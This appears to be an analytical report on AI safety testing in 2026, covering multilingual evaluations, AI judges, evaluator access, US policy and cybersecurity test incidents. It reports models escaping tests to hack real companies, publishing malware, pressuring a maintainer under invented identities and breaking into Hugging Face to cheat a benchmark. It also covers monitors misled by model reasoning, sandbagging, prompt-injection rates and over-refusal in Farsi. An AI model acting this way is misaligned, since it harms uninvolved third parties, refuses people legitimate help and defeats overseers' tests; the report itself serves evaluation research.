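In the second exercise, people translated the prompts with some help from software, and native speakers checked the results. Human graders accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Scores in most languages were slightly lower than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of the English score. However, both models protected private information less well in English than in some other languages.

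The gap was much larger for prompt injection, in which a request contains hidden instructions meant to override the developer's. When Japan's institute ran this test, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. Such a gap may not show up in an overall average. French answers were only about 1% less acceptable than English ones overall, but 8 to 10 percentage points worse on prompt injection.

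The agents in the third exercise did worse. The stronger one passed between 33% and 57% of its tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one between 14% and 35%. The stronger agent did best in English, but the weaker one did not. These rates reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent that couldn't use the tools could fail some harmless tasks. They are also imprecise. With one run of 156 tasks per language, two languages with the same true pass rate of 46% could differ by up to about 11 points by chance, if the results were independent.

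### Grading the answers

AI models also graded the answers, and people then checked their verdicts. In the second exercise, people found 81 of one model's 400 Japanese answers unacceptable. The AI judge rejected 41 of those and accepted the other 40. It never rejected an answer that people had accepted, so it agreed with them on 90% of the answers even though it missed about half of the unacceptable ones. A tester relying on the judge alone would have reported that 90% of the model's answers were acceptable, but people accepted only 80%. For the other model, the judge missed 19 of 30 unacceptable answers.

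The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful advice anyway. The true disagreement may have been greater, since the human graders could see the judge's verdicts while they worked. In the third exercise, the institutes kept those verdicts on a separate sheet. Disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on the language and the judge, although the tasks were also harder to grade. It was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If a tester uses the same judge for every language, the judge's errors can look like differences between languages.

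### How translation changes a question

Canada's institute found a problem with a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which was meant to test whether a model would help someone break copyright law. The institute had translated its prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the poem's copyright expired in 2016. Helping was therefore legal, so the prompt no longer measured respect for copyright. Test makers often check a translation by having someone else translate it back, but that check would have missed this problem because the translation was accurate.

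In the formula for how an answer depends on a trait, the change of country reduced λᵢ, the strength of that dependence, to about zero. A clumsy translation more often changes αᵢ, the baseline score, by making a question harder for every model. In the third exercise, for example, translators changed a name in a task but not in the software tool the task relied on. The tool then failed, so the agent's score partly reflected the translators' mistake.

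A model can also look safe because it has misunderstood the prompt. One French prompt told a model to avoid discussing space travel and then asked it to decode a scrambled question about the first crewed Moon landing. The model wrongly decoded it as a question about the world's largest country, and graders had to count the answer as acceptable. A more capable model might have decoded the question correctly and failed by answering it.

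Grading can introduce item bias even when the question keeps its meaning. Canada's institute also compared two versions of a ballad about a gunslinger who defends a town with illegal ammunition. The AI judge accepted the English ballad, whose hero was named Caleb, but rejected the Farsi one, whose hero had an Afghan name.

It is less clear what to do when a model answers in the wrong language. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and a further 42% in Mandarin. Its score is weak evidence of how safely it writes Cantonese, but it does reflect the answers a Cantonese speaker would have received. Testers have to decide which of the two to measure before they start grading.

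### Tools, attempts and prompts

In the hacking strand, the institutes changed the agents' settings to see which ones affected the results. Removing either of the two main tools for running commands made no significant difference, probably because each could do much of what the other did. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped the one model with a full comparison.

The number of attempts mattered more. On one of the two benchmarks, the models solved 57% and 49% of the tasks in some but not all of their ten attempts, so a single attempt at each task would have missed many that the models could solve. One model also tended to use a "give up" command long before it ran out of tokens, so its low scores may partly reflect stopping early. Both models were weak on the harder benchmark, so stronger models might make better use of a larger token budget.

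Under the network's guide, evaluators should grade every model by the same criteria, but may need to prompt models differently to find out the most each can do. Similarly, a teacher might give a blind student a history exam in braille and mark it like everyone else's. Evaluators should also record each change they make and its effect, so that others can judge whether one model got more help than another.

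### Whether a clearance in English holds elsewhere

English is usually the cautious choice of language for testing a dangerous ability. The models in the joint exercises produced more nonsense in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, and an attacker who speaks one of those languages can have a request translated into English. A low score in Telugu would therefore be poor evidence that a model is safe, compared with a low score in English. The exception would be a model trained mostly on another language, which testers should also test in that language.

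The opposite is true when a developer relies on safeguards to release a model that has crossed a threshold. Attackers choose the language, so the one with the weakest safeguards matters most. Safeguards against prompt injection were often strongest in English. A result like Astra's 91.5% refusal rate supports a release only if it also holds in the other languages attackers could use. Testing every language would be impractical, but a developer could start with those its model handles well enough to give useful help.

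Safeguards can also be too strict in one language. In Farsi, one model often refused harmless questions about intellectual property that it would answer in English. An English test would also have missed these unnecessary refusals, which disadvantage people who speak Farsi.

### Evaluators' access to unreleased models

A government institute needs the developer's help to test a closed model, especially before release or with the model's refusals removed.

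NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated terms. CAISI can therefore test models from five American developers before release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

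This is good access, but it gives CAISI little power. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that neither the companies nor other federal officials are legally required to act on its findings, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. CAISI's reports on two Chinese models still came out in July, so the public could read about foreign models while the results for American ones stayed private. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that by November the centre had stopped publishing research and had no permanent head, and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

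Money also limits what the centre can do with its access. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts CAISI's budget at $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. A bill in Congress would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. UK AISI's budget is about eight times CAISI's according to Associated Press and almost six times according to Transformer, which also reports that UK AISI has more than three times the staff. Transformer also found that, in their published reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is a rough measure of the quality of each institute's work, since CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

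Private evaluators depend even more on the companies' goodwill. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship between evaluators and the companies they assess, with possible conflicts of interest. In September, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how evaluators should work inside AI companies. The signatories want evaluators who have no other significant business with the company, whose pay does not depend on their findings, and who can disclose what access they had. Disclosure would help readers most, because a finding of no danger means little if the company withheld the relevant version of the model from the evaluator.

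### Washington's request to test first

In late September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, relaying Politico's story, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the report.

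Anthropic had already released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports. The official's remark to Politico that this was the policy for "every new frontier model" suggests a connection to the request, but Anthropic did not give the request as its reason. UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

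On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the restriction, and The Straits Times carried the news in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). American developers can again share models with UK AISI before release.

There was a reasonable case for a short delay. If a model can find unknown flaws in American networks, the US government needs time to fix them, and each extra organisation that holds the model adds some risk of a leak. But a second evaluator is most valuable before release, when it can catch what the first has missed. If the delay lasts beyond the release date, its findings come too late to inform the decision. If two teams each miss a serious flaw 30% of the time and work independently, both will miss it only 9% of the time. UK AISI and CAISI share some benchmarks, so their errors probably overlap, but losing the larger and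 better-funded team would still make it more likely that a model is wrongly cleared. The US could have protected its networks with a fixed head start of a few days or weeks, provided the model wasn't released until both teams had tested it.

### What testing costs developers

In July, NIST started a programme that tests models on hidden data in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Any organisation or individual that accepts the rules can take part, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. However, no release depends on the results, and the five developers with known CAISI agreements are all large or well funded.

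The cost of a gating evaluation depends mostly on whether it needs people. The hacking strand of the third joint exercise had 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. That is at most about 3 billion tokens for each model, which would cost about $30,000 at $10 per million tokens. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took up to 23,868 hours of participants' time, which would cost about $600,000 at $25 an hour, before staff and equipment.

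A test of a given kind costs about the same whether the developer is large or small. A $600,000 test would barely affect a company with billions in revenue, but it would take a tenth of the budget of a company that spends $6 million a year. Large companies also have staff who can design tests and deal with officials. Requiring developers to run human trials would therefore favour large companies, even if that was not the intent.

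The evidence that this has happened is weak. Large companies hold the CAISI agreements, but they also build most American frontier models, so one would expect that pattern even without favouritism. One federal plan would even favour open-weight developers. According to people familiar with the meeting, cited in GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*, White House officials told companies that the government would review only closed models for security risks. A small company with a closed model would still face review.

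Evaluators can download open-weight models without a special agreement, which makes outside testing easier. But a developer that has published its weights cannot withdraw them or force users to add a filter, so it has to finish its testing before release. A closed developer can release a model to a few customers, watch what happens and tighten the safeguards later.

### Equal testing for equal risk

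The strongest reason not to exempt small developers from testing is that their models can do the same harm as a large company's, such as helping someone engineer a virus. An exemption based on size would also be easy to exploit, since a large company could release a risky model through a small affiliate. Governments could instead help small developers with the cost while holding them to the same standard. They could pay for the tests or let several companies share a trial, as Hong and colleagues did when they gave participants models from three developers.

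Testing in stages would also reduce the cost. Suppose 50 small developers each have a new model. Running a $600,000 human trial on each model would cost $30 million, three times CAISI's annual budget. Screening each with a $30,000 automated test would cost $1.5 million, and if five then needed the full trial, the total would be $4.5 million. The screening test would have to err towards false alarms, because a model it falsely cleared would never reach the trial. The network's guide leaves open whether evaluations that use less computing power count as good practice, so governments would first need to check the automated test against the human trial.

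Keeping risk equal can also require different cut scores. Two models may have the same ability, but if one is open-weight, its developer can never withdraw it, so there is a case for stricter limits on it. If a small company's model only matches what people can already download elsewhere, releasing it adds little danger, so the cheap test should usually be enough.

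## Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

In 2026, badly run tests of AI models harmed outsiders. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment online. Meta and Google later confirmed similar cases.

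The four incidents are failures of administration, one of Kunnan's five criteria, and they also affect how far the scores can be trusted. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Anthropic regularly runs these exercises before it releases a model.

### An open connection that nobody noticed

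Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security firm that built the test environments. Neither company had properly checked the routes to the internet beforehand or monitored the runs as they happened. Anthropic began investigating only after OpenAI disclosed a breach of its own on 21 July.

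Anthropic's search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts, so the company did not find the earliest incident, from January, until August. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic described the effects as follows:

| Model | Runs | Effect on outsiders | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Entered a third party's system and read one person's information | Computing budget ran out |
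| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took a company's user data and, in at least one run, deleted an account | The system stopped responding (in the run studied most closely) |
| Internal research model | 1 | Entered a company's application | Model concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Time ran out |

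Other faults in the tests made things worse. The fictional company that Opus 4.7 was meant to attack had almost the same name as a real one. Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to quit eight times, but the quit command did not work.

### Anthropic's change of mind

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had mostly described the real systems as part of the exercise. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

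Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies classed 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly classed the evidence that way in its written reasoning for only 1% of its actions. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing a task.

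The later work also weakened Anthropic's more hopeful July finding that its newest model stopped by itself once it recognised a real target. When researchers restarted that model from the same point many times, it stopped in only about 5.5% of trials, so the original run was a poor guide to what the model would usually do.

Anthropic investigated itself in both reports, and its conclusions changed within six weeks. It has since given METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

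### Meta, Google and a shared testing firm

Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed it to a configuration error, and Willison (2026) quotes a Meta statement that names Irregular as the firm responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta promised a full retrospective. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned whether Meta could detect such behaviour as it happened and asked how it authorised tests with weaker safeguards. Meta's release report for the model, Muse Spark 1.1, describes the process that led to its deployment. A useful retrospective would state whether the faulty test counted towards the decision to deploy.

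In May, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies that shared names with fictional test targets, but the incidents became public only in September. Until then, Google had been one of the few AI labs without a disclosed security lapse, Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* reports that Google kept the incidents private because it thought its safety measures had worked, as Gemini stopped each time it identified the company as real. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google also said that no harm resulted and that the behaviour was not misalignment.

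Google's conclusion is too confident. A model that stops in only 37% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of stopping in all three. And Gemini stopped only after it had broken in.

Irregular worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes testing leading companies' models for security risks before deployment. Sharing a specialist firm saves money and may improve the tests. But one fault in the firm's test environment can distort several companies' results at once, so similar results from those companies are weaker evidence than they seem.

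A sealed environment would not have prevented every incident that summer, because OpenAI's models got out of one by exploiting an unknown flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had deliberately given its models internet access. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one security challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35.

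### Who bears the harm

These incidents harmed people before anyone had a test result to act on, whereas a false clearance does harm after a release decision. The victims included outside companies and customers whose data the models took. None of them had agreed to take part in the tests, and the first two companies Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

In the most serious British case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but it acknowledged that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert. Anthropic was also fortunate in that the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's software all belonged, it believes, to security firms that install new software to inspect it.

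The developer learns from a test, but strangers bear part of the risk. It seems fair that whoever runs the test should prevent harm to them, tell any victims quickly and pay for repairs. Anthropic and Google informed the companies affected. UK AISI detected its incident through monitoring within days and stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident.

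### What a faulty test can still show

A model that breaks into a real company during a flawed test has still demonstrated that it can do so. The break-in may even be better evidence than a simulated one, although the targets in Anthropic's first three incidents had weak defences. A success in a flawed test can therefore support stronger safeguards.

When a test is faulty, a model's failure can't justify clearing the model for deployment. Opus 4.6 could not have captured its flag after its target became unreachable, so a zero on that run doesn't measure its skill. In some of the British runs, an error in the prompt made the task look impossible within the rules. Testers who count such runs as failures will underestimate the model's capability.

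Internet access can also raise a score. If a model finds the answer online, its score no longer measures the skill the task was meant to test. In OpenAI's case, breaking into another company to cheat would make the benchmark score worthless, but it would also be strong evidence of hacking ability. Testers need to report the two findings separately.

Runs can also affect each other. In the British test, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and materials. Opus 4.7 came across accounts that other AI runs had probably left in the real company's system. Ten attempts that share information this way provide less evidence than ten independent ones.

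Anthropic counted seven runs that did serious damage, out of more than 141,000. Those seven would hardly change an average score, but the open connection could also have affected scores in runs that harmed no one. Anthropic did not give corrected scores in its July and August accounts. A developer that wants to keep using such a test should find and remove every run with the fault, then check whether the model still falls on the same side of the cut score. If it doesn't, or if too few runs remain, the developer should repeat the test.

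Even a properly run test can mislead if its results are noisy. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The version trained without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found that version more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. Any difference in safety was too small for the tests to detect reliably, so the results did not show that the two versions were equally safe.

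### Conditions to fix and report

After the incidents, Anthropic asked outside testers to follow a set of rules, which it published in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science offers broader guidance on automated tests. The table draws on both.

| Condition | Before the test | With the score |
|---|---|---|
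| Instructions | State the permitted targets, actions and networks | The full prompt and any changes to it |
| Tools | Choose the software and internet access | What the model could use, and which safeguards were off |
| Computing budget | Set limits on time, tokens and reasoning | The limits, and how often runs reached them |
| Attempts | Set the number and the rule for combining them | The result of every attempt |
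| Elicitation | Keep tuning tasks apart from final tasks | The settings tried and rejected |
| Grading | Use the same criteria for every model | How well the grader agrees with people |
| Environment | Verify the isolation and confirm that each task is solvable | The model version, its host and any faults found |

Anthropic now wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". This instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured. The old wording only described the environment, and when that description turned out to be false, it gave the model a reason to treat real systems as fake.

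Wording can change a model's behaviour a great deal. When Anthropic replayed moments from the Opus 4.7 incident, the model engaged with the real company in about 69% of trials. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to about 23%, and a firm message from the operator cut it to zero. But the effect of an instruction can fade. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the rules was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. Testers therefore also need a monitor that can end a run in progress.

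The monitor can be misled too. One of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could read that reasoning, in which the model repeatedly called the environment a simulation.

### Computing budgets and attempts

The evidence on computing budgets is mixed. A larger token limit barely helped one model in the joint hacking exercise, but the International Network's guide cites UK AISI work in which larger budgets led to higher success rates on cybersecurity tasks. The effect probably depends on whether a model can use the extra budget well. Testers should try several budgets and report whether the score has levelled off. If it is still rising at the highest budget, a low score doesn't show that the model is safe in the hands of users with larger budgets.

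A larger budget also gives a model more time to do damage. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 of its 2,074 actions failing to break into the simulated target before it found the real company. Stopping it at that point would have prevented the harm to the company without changing the score.

The rule for combining attempts can matter more than the number of attempts. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and testers give it five independent attempts. Its average score is 30%. If one success is enough to count a task as solved, it scores 83%, but if at least three attempts must succeed, it scores 16%. The one-success rule is suitable for assessing the risk from an attacker who can check the results, while the average or the majority rule is more useful to a company that wants a dependable assistant.

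### Grading

A capture-the-flag exercise is graded on whether the model submits the flag, which doesn't show whether the model found it by the intended route. Simple grading rules can reward the wrong thing. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an evaluation of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of one benchmark's airline-booking tasks.

When people or AI models grade the answers, raw agreement between them can be misleading because graders sometimes agree by chance. A standard correction is

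(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The AI judge that missed half of one model's unacceptable Japanese answers agreed with people 90% of the time. Because both accepted most answers, they would have agreed about 74% of the time by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement is about 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 when scores decide deployment, which that judge would not have met. Caban surveyed 55 papers on testing AI agents and found that 26 reported no statistic of this kind. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate known problems, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. The 0.80 minimum is a judgement, and meeting it does not prove that the graders are measuring the right thing, because two graders can make the same mistake.

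### Elicitation in practice

Elicitation is mostly trial and error. Testers change a setting, read what the model did, and try again. They need to do this on tasks they don't use for the final score.

Suppose testers try 20 prompts on the same 25 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. If the results are independent, luck alone will usually lift the best prompt's score to nearly 70%. In a test of dangerous ability, that could cause a false alarm.

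The International Network recommends starting with two to five tasks for exploration, then, as a rule of thumb, using 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score. This split prevents the error but leaves fewer tasks for the decision. In the earlier example, using 25 final tasks instead of 100 would raise the risk of clearing the model by chance from about 2% to 15%. For a gating evaluation, testers should first work out how many final tasks the decision needs and then write extra ones for tuning.

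Testers also have to check that they have the right model and that it is working properly. The same model can perform differently depending on which company hosts it, because some hosts run compressed copies or limit how much text the model can read. Reproducing a published score first, as CAISI did with Chinese models, can reveal such problems.

### Identical conditions or the best conditions

Testers can give every model the same prompt, tools and budget, or give each model whatever brings out its best performance. Identical conditions make it easier to tell why scores differ, but they can favour a model that happens to suit them.

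Suppose two models are equally good at finding security flaws, and a model is cleared for deployment if it scores below 60%. With a shared set of tools, one scores 70% and the other scores 50% because it handles those tools badly. With tools that suit each model, both score 72%. Testing with the shared tools would wrongly clear the second model and give its developer an unfair advantage over the first model's developer. The decision should rest on the 72% scores because an attacker can choose the tools that work best.

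The drawback of seeking a model's best performance is that the score depends on the testers' skill and effort. A developer knows its own model's quirks and may get more out of it than a government institute can. Nobody can prove they have found that best performance, so the score is a lower limit on the model's ability.

Testers could compromise by giving each model the same effort, such as 40 hours of expert tuning and a fixed computing budget, while letting the prompts and tools differ. They could also publish a score under shared conditions, so that outsiders could compare models and see how much the tuning added. Producing both scores costs more, but a gating evaluation should at least include the best-performance score, since a model's worst risks depend on what it can do when people use it well.

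Trying to draw out a model's full capabilities also makes testing more dangerous. UK AISI had allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters because real attackers might have both advantages. It now plans to restrict which parts of the internet a model can reach and require a specific justification for any access. Testers could reproduce much of the internet inside a sealed environment, but an imperfect copy may hide some abilities and can make it more obvious that the model is being tested.

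### When a model recognises a test

A test that a model recognises can still measure what the model can do if it tries its best, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model will behave when it isn't being tested. Testers usually can't be sure that the model tried its best, so a low score might mean that it lacks the ability or that it held back.

Anthropic's study of Mythos 5 shows that a model's stated view of its situation can change while its actions stay the same. Researchers replayed the point at which the model was about to commit to publishing malicious software. When they added signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went beyond the exercise about 45% of the time. It dropped its original plan only when told explicitly that the system was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those trials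 it looked for a simulated alternative.

In simulated versions of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation. This could mean that they act recklessly whenever they can find an excuse, or that they would have stopped if the systems had been real. The AI that ran the simulations was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

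In these tests, models may have behaved worse because they thought nothing was real. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. Testers therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming the true risk is always higher than the measured risk.

Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 10 of 100 runs and recognises the test in 80 of the 100. If testers know only these totals, its success rate when it does not recognise the test could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. It would be 0% if all ten successes came from the 80 runs in which it recognised the test, and 50% if they all came from the other 20.

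Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test only partly solves this problem. The International Network recommends reporting such remarks, but warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so. Mythos 5's remarks about simulation also did not reliably show what it could infer from the evidence. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers described the question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. UK AISI could not be certain when its agents understood that they were acting on the real world.

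Testers can get better evidence by varying how artificial the environment looks and checking whether the score changes. If a model scores 20% when the environment looks artificial and 60% when it looks real, the 20% can't justify clearing the model. If it scores 20% in both, the result is more reassuring, although the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

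## The classified US benchmark for frontier models

Testers often keep their tasks private so that developers can't train models on them. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which orders a test that is secret in almost every respect, including the score that counts as dangerous. Two months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made government review of new models mandatory, and that a later one would have given officials 90 days with each model. The signed order makes the review voluntary and asks for up to 30 days.

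### What Section 3 of the order sets up

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to produce a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers for handling those models. NIST has only a consulting role, although its AI centre, CAISI, already tests unreleased models under agreements with five developers.

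The Director of the NSA makes the "determination" after consulting other officials. Read literally, this word refers to setting the threshold, and the order doesn't name anyone to decide whether a particular model has crossed it. Most commentators assume that the Director does both.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days and work with them to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the 30 days come before release to those partners, not before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have exclusive access.

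Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. A later clause states that the order creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government in court.

The test covers only cyber abilities. A model that could guide someone through making a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered, so a finding that a model isn't covered doesn't show that it is safe in other areas.

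### From the June order to December

The government was limiting releases before it had finished the framework. On 26 June, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the administration's request. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of access process to become "the long-term default" (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026).

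The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time but would not disclose its contents. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework itself was unclassified but still unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* describes a letter from five senators asking for an unclassified account of the policy, with a classified annex if necessary. The senators warned that customers might switch to Chinese models if a "black-box" process could cut off American ones without notice. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for the framework's release.

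Early that month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the government had reviewed Astra before its release. "But we of course did it," he said of the voluntary process, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. He also called the review "productive", which does not show whether the NSA designated Astra a covered model or what it found. A full 30-day review ending with Astra's release on 3 September would have begun on 4 August, three days before OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. The government therefore either started testing before OpenAI made its doubts public or took less than the full 30 days.

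The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. By then six companies had signed a separate White House accord, which is also voluntary. Each promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Those auditors will check the companies' own controls, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing.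 The accord therefore does nothing to open the NSA's benchmark to outside checks.

### Which parts need to be secret

A test has several parts, and the case for secrecy is much stronger for some than for others.

| Part of the test | Main danger in publishing it | What the government could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and answers | Developers train on them, and attackers copy them | Only retired tasks |
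| Methods | They may reveal the NSA's own techniques | Number of attempts, computing budget, which safeguards were off |
| Cut score | Developers aim just below it | The dangerous ability in words, and perhaps the number |
| Result | Thieves learn which model to steal | The full result to the developer, and "covered" or "not covered" to the public |
| Reasons | They may expose tasks or unrepaired flaws | An edited version to the developer, and a summary to the public |

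The tasks need the most protection. Once a set of tasks leaks, nobody can trust the scores, and the testers have to write new tasks. In cybersecurity a leak can also do direct harm. During OpenAI's tests, Astra exploited two previously unreported flaws, so a full record of those runs would have been instructions for attacking software still in use.

A Semafor columnist partly defends broader secrecy, arguing that the government has little to hide because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. On this view, the review's real purpose is to give the government a head start on new attacks and defences, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a fair point about the 30 days of access. The validity of a score depends on how officials use it. A rough test is enough if they use a high score only to decide which models to examine first, because a false alarm then does little harm.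 They need much better evidence to hold back a release on the basis of that score.

Without seeing the tasks, a developer can't precisely train a model to score just below the cut score, even if it knows that score. This weakens the argument that the cut score should be hidden to prevent such training. Suppose the NSA designates any model that solves at least 12 of 20 hidden tasks. A developer that reduced its model's true success rate to 50% would still face a 25% chance of designation. Lowering that chance to about 6% would mean reducing the success rate to 40%, which would make the model less capable unless it was only hiding its ability. A developer willing to make a model hide its ability could have it fail every hacking task without knowing the cut score.

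Describing the threshold in words reveals even less. OpenAI and Google publish descriptions of the abilities that trigger their safeguards, and their tests still work. In Florida, too, the courts wanted pupils to know which skills the state would test, while the questions stayed secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that the government should publish the kinds of ability that lead to designation, the standard of evidence, and how the NSA Director decides. Before it finishes training a model, a developer should be able to predict whether the government will want to review that model.

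A company can't prepare for a standard it doesn't know. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that even the administration didn't know which safety measures would satisfy it. If that was right, secrecy was hiding the fact that no standard existed. Outsiders can't tell whether the August framework set one.

### The comparison with export controls

De Mooy uses export control as a model for a partly secret process. For decades, the government has published technical thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a chip, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could work out their obligations without seeing any secrets.

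The comparison shows that national security doesn't require secrecy about everything. But the maker of an encryption key knows its length from the design. A model's hacking score depends on how testers run the test, so a developer couldn't reliably tell from a published cut score whether its model was above or below it.

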